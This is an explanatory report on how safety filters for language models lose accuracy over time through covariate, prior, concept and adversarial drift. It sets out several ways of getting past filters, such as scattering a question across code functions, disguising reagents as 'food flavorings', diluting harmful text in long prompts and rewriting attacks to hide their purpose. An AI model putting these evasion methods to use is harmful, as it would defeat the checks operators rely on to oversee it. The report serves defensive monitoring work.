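# Classifier drift and the upkeep of safety filters for language models

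## What is a safety filter, and what can make it drift?

A safety filter is a classifier that runs alongside a deployed language model and scores requests, answers or whole exchanges for harm. When the score is high enough, the filter triggers a block, a warning or a second check. Companies use safety filters because training a model to refuse harmful requests has never worked reliably. Users keep finding jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model to answer requests its developer trained it to refuse. The filter adds another defence, and the operator (the company that runs the service) can change it without changing the main model, which answers users.

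A filter learns from examples that its developer collected or generated at one point in time. After that, users may change how they write, attackers may find new tricks, the operator may rewrite the policy on what counts as harmful, or a newer model may replace the main model. Any of these changes, known as drift, can alter how well the filter works. An operator can easily miss drift because live traffic does not come with correct answers to check the filter against.

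### Where a filter sits and what it reads

A common arrangement uses two filters. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a system with one classifier on the user's request and another on the main model's answer. The first can stop a request before the main model writes anything. The second scores the answer after every token (a word or piece of a word) as it streams to the user, estimating whether the complete answer will be harmful. If a score passes a set level, the system cuts the answer off. Both classifiers are language models that Anthropic fine-tuned on synthetic examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. Because the policy enters the filters through their training data, editing the list changes nothing until someone retrains them.

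A filter that checks only one side of a conversation can miss some attacks. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two. An attacker can scatter a forbidden question across several innocent-looking functions in a piece of code and ask the main model to reassemble it. An attacker can also have the model answer in substitutions, such as calling chemical reagents "food flavorings", so that the answer on its own looks like cookery. The paper addresses these attacks with an exchange classifier, which scores the answer together with the request that produced it. Testers found 2 high-risk vulnerabilities in 226,000 attempts against this design and 13 in 695,000 against the older pair of classifiers, so the new design's rate per attempt was about half. Two finds are too few to estimate that ratio reliably, and the two systems guarded different main models,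 but a lower rate is consistent with scoring both sides together.

All the filters so far are external classifiers: separate models that read text. The alternative is a probe, a small classifier that reads the main model's activations, the long vectors of numbers that the main model computes at each layer as it processes the text. In its simplest form a probe is a weighted sum,

$$s = \sigma(w \cdot z + b),$$

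where $z$ is the activation vector, $w$ and $b$ are learned weights, and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into a number between 0 and 1. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes of this family and some more elaborate ones to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A probe costs very little to run, since the main model has already computed $z$ in the course of answering. The price is that $w$ fits the activations of one particular model.

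Operators often combine the two kinds in a cascade, where a filter that needs little compute checks all traffic and passes suspicious cases to one that needs more. In the version that Kramár and colleagues tested, the probe has two cut-offs. Traffic that scores below the lower one passes, traffic that scores above the upper one triggers the filter, and a language model classifies the rest. Cunningham and colleagues use a probe as the first stage and a combination of probe and external classifier as the second. In both designs, a harmful exchange with a low first-stage score goes straight to the user, however good the second stage is, so drift in the first stage can make the whole cascade fail.

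Filters also differ in what happens when they fire. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, a request to Claude Fable 5 that sets off a classifier goes to Opus 5, a model less capable in biology. A filter can also check much more text than the last message. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that the checks cover everything the model reads, including its memory of earlier conversations. The filter therefore has to be right about a wider range of text.

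### How to measure a filter's errors

A filter gives each exchange a score and acts when the score exceeds a threshold the operator picks. A lower threshold catches more harm but also flags more innocent users. In their early systems, Cunningham and colleagues set the threshold so that the classifier flagged 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Anthropic accepted far more false alarms for Fable 5. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* describes a "safety margin", a setting so strict that the filter triggers on many requests the company knows are probably benign.

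Recall is the share of harmful exchanges that the filter catches. The false positive rate is the share of harmless exchanges that it flags. Each is calculated from one class only. Precision is the share of flagged exchanges that are harmful. It is calculated from both classes, so it depends heavily on how common harmful exchanges are.

A hypothetical chat service, which later sections also use, illustrates the difference. It handles 1,000,000 exchanges a day, and in 2,000 of them the user asks for something harmful. The main model refuses 95% of those requests and gives a harmful answer to the other 100. Only these 100 count as harmful exchanges; the 1,900 refusals count as harmless because the user got no harmful content. The filter reads whole exchanges, with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1%. It therefore catches 90 of the harmful exchanges, misses 10, and wrongly flags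 about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Of the roughly 1,090 exchanges it flags each day, 90 are harmful, so its precision is about 8%.

That figure sounds like a broken filter, but it mostly reflects how rare harm is. With $\pi$ for the share of harmful exchanges, $r$ for recall and $f$ for the false positive rate,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}.$$

Here $\pi$ is one in ten thousand, so even a tiny $f$ produces more false flags than true ones. If a filter with the same $r$ and $f$ screened requests instead, where 2,000 items a day are harmful, it would catch 1,800 of them and raise 998 false flags, a precision of 64%.

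Researchers often report AUC, the probability that the filter scores a random harmful item above a random harmless one. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUC is convenient for comparing filters because it needs no threshold, but it averages over all false positive rates, including those no operator would tolerate. Suppose the scores of harmful and harmless exchanges each followed a bell curve of the same width. Even a filter with an AUC of 0.95 would then catch only about 22% of harmful exchanges at a false positive rate of 0.1%. To match the invented filter's 90%, it would need an AUC of about 0.999.

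A filter is calibrated if its scores work as probabilities, so that about nine in ten exchanges with a score of 0.9 are harmful. A filter can rank every exchange correctly and still be badly calibrated, for instance if all its scores are too high. The usual summary measure, expected calibration error, is the average gap between the filter's confidence and its accuracy.

### The kinds of drift

The standard way to describe the traffic is a joint distribution $P(x,y)$, where $x$ is the text and $y$ its correct label, harmful or harmless. It splits in two ways:

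$$P(x,y) = P(y|x)\,P(x) = P(x|y)\,P(y).$$

*From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (Bayram, Ahmed and Kassler, 2022), a survey of the field, defines drift as a change in the joint distribution $P(x,y)$ between two points in time and sorts cases by which factor of the distribution changed.

Covariate shift changes $P(x)$ but not $P(y|x)$. People write different things, but the correct label for any given text stays the same. Suppose the invented service becomes popular in a city where people mix two languages in one sentence. A request for help with stalking is just as harmful in the mixture as in plain English, but the filter's training data contained few such sentences. If the filter's recall is 92% on English and 52% on mixed text, and mixed text makes up 5% of harmful exchanges, overall recall is $0.95 \times 0.92 + 0.05 \times 0.52$, or 90%. If the mixed share rises to 30%, overall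 recall drops to 80% and daily misses double from 10 to 20, even though the filter hasn't changed.

Covariate shift does not always make a filter perform worse. If the new traffic is of a kind the filter already classified accurately, performance stays the same or recall even rises. Bayram and colleagues note that drift detectors that compare distributions of text or scores therefore raise some false alarms, when the data has changed but accuracy has not.

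In prior shift, $P(y)$ changes and $P(x|y)$ stays the same. The share of harmful traffic rises or falls, but the mix of exchanges within the harmful and harmless classes doesn't change. For example, a video might lead ten times as many people to ask the service the same kinds of harmful question in similar wording.

Concept shift is a change in $P(y|x)$, so that the same text gets a different correct label. For example, an operator might decide in March that instructions for opening locks without a key, which were previously allowed, now break the rules. The same lock-picking answers that the filter correctly passed in February would then be misses. Changes in language can also cause concept shift, as when a harmless word becomes the street name of a drug. A policy edit usually changes the correct label for only a small group of similar texts, so an average over all traffic may hardly move.

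These kinds of drift overlap more than their definitions suggest. If the text always determined the label, every $P(y|x)$ would be 0 or 1, and prior shift would be a special case of covariate shift. Prior shift is distinct because text is often ambiguous. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives a medical example. A cough is normally weak evidence of pneumonia, but during an epidemic a coughing patient is more likely to have it, even though the disease produces the same symptoms as before. Similarly, a question about how to get into someone's phone is more likely to come from a stalker when there are many more stalkers among the users.

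*Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) notes that $P(x)$ and $P(y|x)$ often change together in practice. Terminology in the literature is inconsistent, which is partly why Bayram and colleagues wrote their survey. They found "concept shift" used both for a change in $P(y|x)$ and for any sudden drift. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) calls a change in $P(x)$ "virtual drift" and a change in $P(y|x)$ "real drift", and adds that detecting real drift typically requires labelled data.

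None of these categories quite fits what happens to a probe when the operator updates the main model. The user's text is the same and so is its correct label, but the updated model encodes that text in different activations. This is representation change. Write the activations as $z = f_\theta(x)$, where $\theta$ stands for the main model's weights. The update replaces $\theta$, every $z$ moves, and the probe goes on applying the old $w$ to the new $z$. From the probe's side this can amount to covariate shift and concept shift at once, since both $P(z)$ and $P(y|z)$ may change. An external classifier is immune to this particular problem, because it gives the same text the same score whichever model wrote it. (A successor may write different answers, but that is a change in the text.)

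### A prior shift, worked through

On a day when the invented service has 1,000 harmful exchanges instead of 100, the filter still catches 90% of them (900) and misses 100. It wrongly flags 999 of the 999,000 harmless exchanges. Precision rises from about 8% to about 47%.

Recall and the false positive rate have not changed, and Lipton and colleagues prove that they cannot change under pure prior shift. A fixed filter's output depends on the true label only through the text, so if harmful texts have the same distribution as before, the filter's outputs on them do too, and likewise for harmless texts. AUC stays the same for the same reason, but calibration gets worse. The filter gives each text the same score as before, while a flagged exchange is now nearly six times as likely to be harmful, so scores that were accurate probabilities on the old traffic are too low on the new traffic.

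An operator who watches only one number can easily misread this. The table compares the ordinary day and the prior shift with two cases where the filter has actually worsened.

| | Ordinary day | Ten times the harm | False positive rate up to 0.18% | Recall down to 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful exchanges | 100 | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
| Caught | 90 | 900 | 90 | 60 |
| Missed | 10 | 100 | 10 | 40 |
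| Wrongly flagged | 1,000 | 999 | 1,800 | 1,000 |
| All flags | 1,090 | 1,899 | 1,890 | 1,060 |
| Precision | 8% | 47% | 5% | 6% |

The second and third columns have almost the same number of flags. In one, the filter is as good as ever and users are misbehaving more; in the other, the filter has become worse and wrongly flags 800 more innocent people a day. Only someone who reads a sample of the flagged exchanges can tell the two cases apart. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) gives a similar warning about his own experiments. His alarm monitors the distribution of scores and does not measure lost accuracy. It may be responding to a changed mix of classes, because his shifted test data consists mostly of harmful prompts while the baseline is benign.

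Calling the filter "as good as ever" is little comfort to the people harmed, because ten times as many harmful answers got through. A change in the model, rather than in its users, could cause the same increase. If a successor model refused only half of the 2,000 harmful requests instead of 95%, the filter would face the same 1,000 harmful exchanges.

Pure prior shift is an idealisation. If many new attackers arrive, some will probably use new wording, and then the proof no longer applies and recall may fall.

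### Sudden drift, gradual drift and old weaknesses

Drift also differs in timing. Sudden drift happens at one moment. In gradual drift, the old and new patterns coexist for a while as the new one slowly takes over. Bayram and colleagues list two more types. Incremental drift is a continuous change with no clear before and after. In recurring drift, an earlier pattern comes back, as questions about cheating might every exam season. They also cite a proposal that a change must persist for some time to count as drift, which would exclude a prank that floods the service for an afternoon.

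The distinction between sudden and gradual drift is useful to an operator because the cause tends to determine which kind occurs. Policy edits and model updates are sudden, and the operator makes them, so it knows the date and can test the filter beforehand. New slang and new user groups mostly arrive gradually and unannounced. Attackers can produce either kind, because a jailbreak may spread slowly through a forum or reach thousands of people in one post.

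A filter can also be wrong from the start. Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, separate two problems that operators often confuse. Traffic can move away from what the filter learned, or the filter may have learned somebody else's policy, as happens when an operator installs a ready-made classifier. To show the second problem without any drift, they added a clause to a written policy saying that an assistant breaks the rules if it agrees to help with a harmful request, even if its answer contains nothing explicitly harmful. Two of their three ready-made classifiers had never been trained on such a rule, and on one of the two datasets their recall was about twelve points lower on this clause than on the rules they had learned. The third classifier had learned the rule and caught 91% of such cases in that dataset.

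Running the current filter on labelled traffic from launch week can separate drift from an original weakness. If the filter makes the same kind of error there, under that week's policy, the weakness is old. In practice the two problems interact. The invented filter had 52% recall on mixed-language text from the first day, but this did little damage because hardly anyone wrote that way. The flaw became serious when the traffic drifted toward such text. Attackers deliberately cause the same kind of shift by sending text that exploits an existing flaw. The scattered-code trick presumably worked against Anthropic's older classifiers from the day they went live, but it started to matter only when somebody found it.

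### Why failures are silent

Silent failure is a loss of accuracy with no error message and no drop in the filter's stated confidence. The filter keeps returning scores at the usual speed and in the usual format. Leong gives the example of a classifier whose accuracy has fallen from 95% to 80%. There is no error signal until correct labels arrive, which typically does not happen in real time, so a periodic offline test may reveal the problem days or weeks later.

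The number of blocked exchanges does not help much. As Sandoval and Topcu point out, harm that the filter misses looks like ordinary passed traffic and leaves the block count unchanged. The count does fall when a filter starts to miss harm that it used to catch, but the fall can be small. In the last column of the table, recall has dropped from 90% to 60% and four times as many harmful answers reach users, yet daily flags have fallen only from 1,090 to 1,060. That is a fall of 30, and a count of that size varies by about 33 from day to day through chance alone.

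A classifier can also remain confident when drift has made it little better than guessing. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier to recognise toxic comments from the vectors that a language model computes for them, then disturbed the vectors of the test comments to imitate an update of the model. Accuracy fell to 51.7% on a test set where guessing gets 50%. Average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and 72% of the wrong answers had a confidence above 0.8. Such a classifier computes confidence from the distance between an item and the dividing line between the classes. The disturbance moved items across the line at random but left many of them far from it, on the wrong side. Because the disturbance was simulated, the experiment is better evidence for what a silent failure looks like than for how often one occurs.

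A filter can fail silently even without drift. Some operators score traffic with reasoning models, which write hidden intermediate text before they answer. Leong asked three such models for safety scores and capped their output at 16 tokens. All three used up the tokens before they reached a score and returned none in 100 attempts. Software that fills in a default value for an empty reply would log a normal-looking number every time.

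Labels would reveal drift, but operators have few of them. To label an exchange, a person or a language model has to read it and apply the written policy, which Sandoval and Topcu treat as feasible offline but impractical for each item of live traffic. User complaints are also lopsided, because a person whose chemistry homework was blocked may well object, while a person who got the harmful answer they wanted has no reason to report it.

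Drift is also hard to measure because harmful exchanges are rare. OpenAI warns in *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* that conversations about psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking are so uncommon that small differences in measurement can change its reported numbers significantly. The invented service has the same problem. Even a good language-model judge might mislabel 1% of harmless exchanges. If it checked all passed traffic, it would flag nearly 10,000 exchanges a day as misses, of which at most 10 would be real. A careful human who read 1,000 randomly chosen passed exchanges a day would find a real miss about once every 100 days. If recall fell to 60%, that would become once every 25 days, and the reader would need many months to be sure that anything had changed.

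## How do changes in what people write degrade a filter?

Operators can rarely count a filter's misses in live traffic, so most of the evidence on drift comes from experiments with labelled text. Some researchers train a classifier on text from one period and test it on text from a later one, which shows how accuracy falls over time. Others compare two collections that differ in some respect, such as length. This shows how much accuracy would change if traffic moved from one kind of text to the other, but not whether traffic will move or how fast.

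### New slang, targets and events

Abusive language often reuses ordinary words. *HALTT* (Franzese, Benamara and colleagues, 2026) narrows more than 21,000 entries from lists of offensive vocabulary to 19 words, among them "snowflake" and "ratchet", that have gained a derogatory sense while keeping their harmless one. The paper builds a lexicon and does not test a filter on it, but the words show how language change can cause both missed abuse and false alarms. A filter whose training data predates the new sense may miss the insult. If the operator then makes the filter treat the word itself as suspicious, it will start flagging harmless questions about snowflakes or ratchet wrenches.

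Events can change vocabulary faster than slang does. Fawcett's early paper *"In vivo" spam filtering* tracked word frequencies in one archive of spam through 2002. Words like "free" and "click" came and went all year. Others surged only briefly, such as "nigeria", "lagos" and "beneficiary", which all peaked in the same week, when a scam about a Nigerian bank account was common. Before that scam, "assistance" was not a strong sign of spam, and a filter trained on mail from that week might have overrated the word for months afterwards. The share of spam also varied, which is prior shift. In a month of one user's mail that Fawcett cites, spam made up 32% of messages on one day and 90% on another.

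Justen, Müller and Niemann (2022), in *No Time Like the Present*, measured how a major event affected a moderation classifier. A large German newspaper gave them 256,173 reader comments from November 2018 to June 2020, along with its moderators' decisions to accept or reject each one. The moderators had rejected about 6.5%. The researchers trained one classifier only on comments from before the final eight months and a second on the same number of comments from the whole period. They then tested both on the same held-out comments from the final eight months.

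The classifier with only old training data reached an overall F1 score of 0.590, and the one with some recent data reached 0.632. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only when both are high. The first classifier's monthly F1 fell steeply, from 0.655 in November 2019 to 0.473 in June 2020. Its largest drop of the winter came in March, as the Covid pandemic took over the news. "Corona" appeared 3,019 times in the comments of March and April. The classifiers used a fixed list of the 3,000 most frequent words and word pairs, so a word missing from the training comments had no effect on how they classified a comment.

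Old training data explains only part of that decline. The second classifier's F1 also fell, from 0.693 to 0.572, which suggests that the later comments were harder to classify for other reasons. The gap between the two classifiers, which grew from about 0.04 to about 0.10 in seven months, is a better estimate of how much old data lowers F1. This estimate is probably still too low, because only a third of the second classifier's training comments came from the final eight months.

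Justen and colleagues also split the data into five blocks of four months, trained a classifier on each block and tested it on all the others. F1 fell by as much as 0.31 on later blocks, but little or not at all on earlier ones. They suggest this is because comments still mention old news stories but cannot mention stories that haven't happened yet. If the same holds for chatbot traffic, a new filter's results on old exchanges will be a poor guide to how well it will work next year.

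New vocabulary easily degrades a classifier that counts words, and there is only weak early evidence that a language model holds up better. According to Justen and colleagues, an Italian study of hate speech on Twitter compared a word-based classifier with one built on BERT, a language model from 2018. Over six months of later posts, the word-based classifier's F1 fell by 0.284 and the BERT classifier's fell by 0.227.

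*Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 newer systems, including GPT-4o, several open models and two commercial moderation tools. Each system labelled Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022 as hateful or not, and the researchers calculated F1 for each year. The scores varied from year to year. On hateful posts, Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier, scored 0.49 in 2017, 0.35 in 2018, 0.51 in 2021 and 0.44 in 2022. GPT-4o had the best average but fell from 0.76 to 0.60 over the six years. Most systems got worse on hateful posts and better on harmless ones. Di Bonaventura and colleagues argue that the models rely on older meanings of words, such as "gammon" as ham, and miss newer ones, such as its use as a political insult.

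Prior shift explains a good part of that trend, however. One of the 20 systems, a small model called FLAN-T5-small, did not correctly identify a single hateful post in any year, so it presumably labelled everything harmless. If $p$ is the share of harmless posts, a classifier that does this gets an F1 on harmless posts of

$$F_1 = \frac{2p}{1+p}.$$

Its scores of 0.671 in 2017 and 0.828 in 2022 imply that hateful posts fell from about 50% of the test data to about 29%. Precision falls as hateful posts become rarer, and F1 falls with it. GPT-4o's two scores for 2017 correspond to a recall of about 81% and a false positive rate of about 31%. Had those rates stayed the same, its F1 on hateful posts would still have dropped from 0.76 to about 0.63 by 2022, which leaves a further drop of only about 0.03 to explain. The falling share of hateful posts explains the year-to-year swings less well,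 because it fell every year while some scores rose and fell. Some of the swings may be due to chance, since the dataset has only 3,000 posts for all six years.

The experiment also gives little evidence about whether a filter gets worse after its release, because most of the posts were written before the models' training ended. Every model with a known cut-off had training data up to 2021 or later. The results do show that posts from some years are harder to classify than posts from others.

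A second experiment isolates the effect of new words. Di Bonaventura and colleagues tested 341 pairs of sentences that differed only in that one used a recent coinage, such as "doomscrolling", where the other used an older expression. Both sentences had the same meaning, so they should have received the same label. Six of the 20 systems changed their answer on more than 10% of the pairs. GPT-4o did so on 9.4% and Perspective API on 2.9%. Larger models were not reliably more consistent than smaller ones. A low rate is not always a good sign, because a system that gives every sentence the same label never changes its answer. The experiment does not track changes over time, but it shows that one unfamiliar word, a very pure form of covariate shift, is enough to change some decisions.

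To see whether scores on standard hate-speech benchmarks predict a filter's stability, Di Bonaventura and colleagues compared the systems' rankings on four such benchmarks with their rankings in the two experiments. Most of the correlations were slightly negative, but with 20 systems the margins of error were wide and all of them included zero. The data therefore can't show whether the benchmarks are useless or weakly useful to an operator trying to choose a stable filter.

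### New uses of the product

Traffic can also change because the product does. An operator might let users paste in whole code repositories, or a school might adopt the service for a course. Kramár and colleagues studied a similar case with probes they built to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes only on short prompts, then tested them on short attacks of under 10,000 tokens and on harmful requests surrounded by a lot of harmless code. These longer prompts can run to about a million tokens.

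A mean-pooled linear probe, which scores every token and takes the average, missed 13.69% of the short attacks and 99.13% of the long ones. The reason is simple arithmetic. With $x_j$ for the activation vector at token $j$ and $n$ for the number of tokens, the probe calculates

$$s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w \cdot x_j.$$

Suppose each token of a harmful request contributes +4, every other token contributes −1, and the probe flags a prompt when the average is above zero. A 200-token prompt with 50 harmful tokens has an average of $(50 \times 4 - 150)/200$, or +0.25, so the probe flags it. If the same 50 tokens are in a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the average is −0.9997, almost the same as the −1 for a prompt with no harmful request. The harmful tokens score as high as before, but they are too small a share of the prompt to bring the average above zero.

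An attention probe replaces the plain average with a weighted one and learns which tokens to weight more heavily, but a long prompt can still dilute the harmful tokens. Suppose the probe gives each harmful token 400 times the weight of an ordinary one. The 50 harmful tokens then carry 99% of the total weight in the 200-token prompt, but only about 2% in the 900,000-token prompt. In the tests, the attention probe missed 9.98% of short attacks and 87.88% of long ones.

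Kramár and colleagues then trained an attention probe on long prompts as well, and its miss rate on long attacks fell to 1.34%. The design could evidently handle long text once its training data included some. However, training cost 22 times as much. The activations for prompts of up to a million tokens did not fit in the chips' memory, so the researchers had to keep moving data in and out during training.

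Their alternative was to change how a probe combines the token scores. A design they call MultiMax has several "heads", each of which scores every token by its own criterion. It takes the highest token score from each head and adds these maximums together:

$$s = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \max_{j}\,(v_h \cdot y_j),$$

where $y_j$ is a processed version of the activation at token $j$, $v_h$ is what head $h$ has learned to look for, and $H$ is the number of heads. Adding harmless text can never lower a maximum, so dilution disappears.

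However, adding harmless text can raise a maximum score, because each extra token could score high by accident. If each harmless token had a one-in-ten-million chance of setting off the probe, independently of the others, a 200-token prompt would cause a false alarm once in 50,000 times, and a 900,000-token prompt about 9% of the time. Kramár and colleagues found many false alarms on long harmless prompts, especially with more heads.

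Kramár and colleagues settled on a compromise for further experiments, a probe that slides a window of ten tokens along the prompt, takes a weighted average within each window, and uses the highest average. Text thousands of tokens away cannot dilute a harmful passage, and one odd token has less influence because the probe averages it with its neighbours. The table gives the error rates they measured.

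| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean over tokens | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.40% | 1.34% | 1.17% |
| MultiMax | 15.31% | 0.4% | 7.76% |
| MultiMax with 20 heads | 9.51% | 0.0% | 82.14% |
| Highest ten-token average | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% |

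Kramár and colleagues set each probe's threshold on short prompts only, so a probe can do badly on long ones because it cannot separate harmful from harmless text or because its scores have all shifted in the same direction. The 20-head MultiMax probe flagged nearly everything and missed nothing, so a higher threshold might have improved its results considerably. The figures in the table are still the relevant ones for an operator that kept its old threshold after allowing long prompts.

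These results compare datasets of short and long prompts. The researchers built the long prompts artificially and put different harmful requests in them. The study doesn't show that Gemini's users moved towards long prompts, or that any deployed probe lost accuracy because of such a move. It does show how large the loss could be, since a probe that caught 86% of attacks before a product change could catch fewer than 1% of the long-prompt attacks that followed.

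External classifiers can have the same weakness. Kramár and colleagues also prompted ordinary language models to classify the text. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the smallest of the three they tried, missed 11% of short attacks and 55% of long ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger model, missed 9% of short attacks and 6% of long ones, so length alone does not necessarily defeat a filter that reads text.

Adding the new kind of text to the training data does not always solve the problem. Kramár and colleagues trained their probes on conversations that start innocently and become malicious over several turns. On new conversations of this type, a probe with a ten-token window missed 26%, and an attention probe missed 36%. The artificial training conversations may have been too unlike the test ones, or intent that builds up over many messages may be harder to detect.

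New uses can also increase false alarms while recall stays the same. Kramár and colleagues' test data included legitimate security questions, such as requests to explain a famous breach or to check one's own code for weaknesses. The probe with the ten-token window flagged 6.7% of them, compared with 0.7% of ordinary short coding prompts. Suppose a university security course brings 5,000 such exchanges a day to the invented service, replacing 5,000 ordinary ones, and the service's filter flags 6.7% of them. That would add about 330 wrongful flags to the usual 1,000. The filter would wrongly flag about one in fifteen of the students' questions, although the service's overall false positive rate would rise only from 0.10% to 0.13%.

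### Attackers who respond to the filter

The idea that a filter changes the traffic it has to classify comes from early work on spam. Spammers got past the first filters by padding messages with innocent words and breaking up suspicious ones with punctuation. When filter designers noticed these tricks, spammers switched to new ones. In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues pointed out that ordinary methods for handling concept drift let the data change over time but not in response to the classifier. They proposed treating the problem as a game between the two sides.

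In their model, the filter adds up the evidence from each feature of a message, such as the presence of a word, and flags the message if the total is above a threshold. The spammer can alter features, but each alteration has a cost. Part of the cost is that a heavily disguised advertisement sells less. For a message $x$ that the filter would flag, the spammer finds the cheapest altered version $x'$ that the filter would pass, and sends it if

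$$W(x,x') < \Delta U,$$

where $W$ is the total cost of the alterations and $\Delta U$ is what the spammer gains by getting a message through. Otherwise the spammer leaves the message alone.

The rule explains why attackers' text moves towards the filter's errors. The spammer has no reason to make a message look more innocent than necessary, so altered messages tend to end up just below the threshold. The rule also explains why the text moves again after an update, because retraining changes which features count as evidence. The old disguise may then fail, and the spammer solves the same problem against the new filter. An update that made every disguise cost more than $\Delta U$ would stop this spammer altogether, but one that blocks only the latest disguise leaves the next cheapest one available.

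Dalvi and colleagues assume that both sides know everything about each other, including how the filter works, and they mostly analyse a single move by each side. Real attackers know less and get many tries. Still, the model captures the attacker's deliberate response to the filter, which ordinary drift lacks. *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (2018) defines adversarial drift as a change in the malicious class alone that depends on the deployed classifier and that the attacker makes to defeat it. An attacker discards any change that doesn't work, whereas changes in slang may or may not hurt a filter.

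A small change in traffic can greatly reduce a filter's recall. In the invented service, suppose 30 of the 100 daily harmful exchanges change to a form that the filter catches only 10% of the time. The filter still catches 63 of the other 70 but only 3 of these 30, so recall falls from 90% to 66% and daily misses rise from 10 to 34. Only 30 exchanges in a million have changed, and daily flags fall from 1,090 to 1,066, a drop too small for anyone to notice.

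Attackers can degrade a filter without understanding it. For example, a harmful request might have two phrasings, one that the filter catches 90% of the time and one that it catches 10% of the time. If each attacker reuses a phrasing that worked and switches after a block, nine in ten attempts will eventually use the second phrasing, even if everybody starts with the first. Recall will fall from 90% to $0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.1$, or 18%. In reality, the decline would be slower or smaller because some people give up after a block and operators ban some accounts. But people can also share phrasings that work, so that others don't have to search for them.

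The best measurements of jailbreak drift come from Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*. They collected about 3,900 jailbreak prompts and 19,650 harmless ones, dated from February to December 2023, and fine-tuned a small language model on the first month to tell them apart. Without further training, the model's miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the following nine months, at a false positive rate of 0.1%. At a false positive rate of 1%, it missed only 2.5% in the last month. The same drift therefore led to more missed jailbreaks under a strict limit on false positives, which any large service needs.

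The study's timeline is partly simulated. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks are random daily draws, weighted towards prompts that were popular or rising that day, from 76 prompts on a website where users voted for the ones that worked. With so few distinct prompts, a single popular one that the detector misses could noticeably change the miss rate. The harmless prompts are real requests with real dates.

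Piet and colleagues assume attackers don't know about the detector or don't adapt to it. They think jailbreaks changed because developers trained their main models to resist the known ones. If so, the rise to 5.5% came from drift that nobody aimed at the detector, and attackers trying to get past it would probably have raised the figure further.

In a separate test, Piet and colleagues collected prompts from two automated attack methods whose output looks quite unlike the human-written jailbreaks in their dataset. Among the prompts that drew a harmful answer from a language model, even a detector retrained every week caught only 10% from one method and 14% from the other. The 10% in the worked example is therefore a realistic figure for a form of attack that the filter's training data did not cover, though this test compares datasets and does not show such prompts becoming common among real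 users.

Disguise had a smaller but still large effect in the Gemini experiments. Kramár and colleagues had a language model rewrite each short attack to hide its purpose, then checked that the answers were still harmful. Most of the filters missed between a fifth and a half of the rewritten attacks. The probe with the ten-token window missed about 42% of them, compared with 9% of the originals. One probe missed only about 4%, but it flagged 44% of long harmless prompts, so it would be unusable on a service that allows long prompts.

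Those rates probably understate what a patient attacker could do. The researchers call the test adaptive, but the final version rewrote each attack only once and used no feedback from the filter. They also tried a more complicated method that refined its attempts, but it did not do significantly better. A person can try again after a failure, and if each new rewriting had an independent 42% chance of getting past the probe, at least one of three attempts would succeed about 80% of the time. Kramár and colleagues accept that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, and cite other researchers who argue that doing so is extremely hard and perhaps impossible.

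Operators therefore tend to answer attacks one round at a time, as Anthropic did when it replaced its first Constitutional Classifiers with a design that addressed known ways around them. Training on attacks can make a filter better at stopping similar ones, but some evidence suggests that it does not help with ordinary changes in language. In *Hatevolution*, Di Bonaventura and colleagues tested several systems, including four versions of a hate-speech classifier based on RoBERTa, a relative of BERT. Its developers had trained these versions on successive rounds of examples that people wrote to fool such classifiers. The first version had the highest F1 averaged across the years, at 0.598, while the later three scored 0.553, 0.564 and 0.592. The first version was also the least likely to change its answer when a sentence contained a new word, doing so on 3.5% of sentence pairs, against 5.0%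 to 6.5% for the others.

Three more rounds of adversarial examples brought no visible gain on posts by people who were not trying to fool the filter, though the first and last versions' F1 scores are too close to show that the extra rounds did harm. An operator that retrains its filter only on newly discovered attacks can still fail to keep up with changes in how its other users write.

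## Does a filter that reads text survive a change of main model?

An operator can attach an external classifier to any main model that produces text, so the filter keeps running when a new model replaces the old one. But the text it reads may change. If the new model writes differently, refuses more often or has more knowledge, the same filter can have lower recall, lower precision or more damaging misses.

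### What a successor changes in the text

Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, tested how style alone affects safety filters. They had a language model rewrite 100 answers, half of them harmful, in three styles: bullet points, a news report and a story. Human labels for the new versions matched the original labels almost perfectly, so only the presentation had changed. The researchers then ran four open safety filters on every version.

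A classifier from the HarmBench project missed 12% of the original harmful answers and 36% of the same answers told as stories. The miss rate of another filter, WildGuard, rose from 2% to 12%, while that of LLaMA Guard 3 fell slightly. Bullet points made all four filters slightly more accurate. The test included only 50 harmful answers, so a change of two percentage points is a single answer, but the HarmBench classifier's 24-point increase is 12 answers. A new main model that used more lists would probably not make these filters less accurate, but one that wrote more stories might.

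A filter that reads only the first 500 tokens of an answer could work well on a terse model but miss harm later in a wordier successor's answers. A change in language can also matter. If the invented service's old model always answered in English and its successor replies in whatever mixture of languages the user writes, more of the exchange would be the kind of text on which the filter's recall is only 52%.

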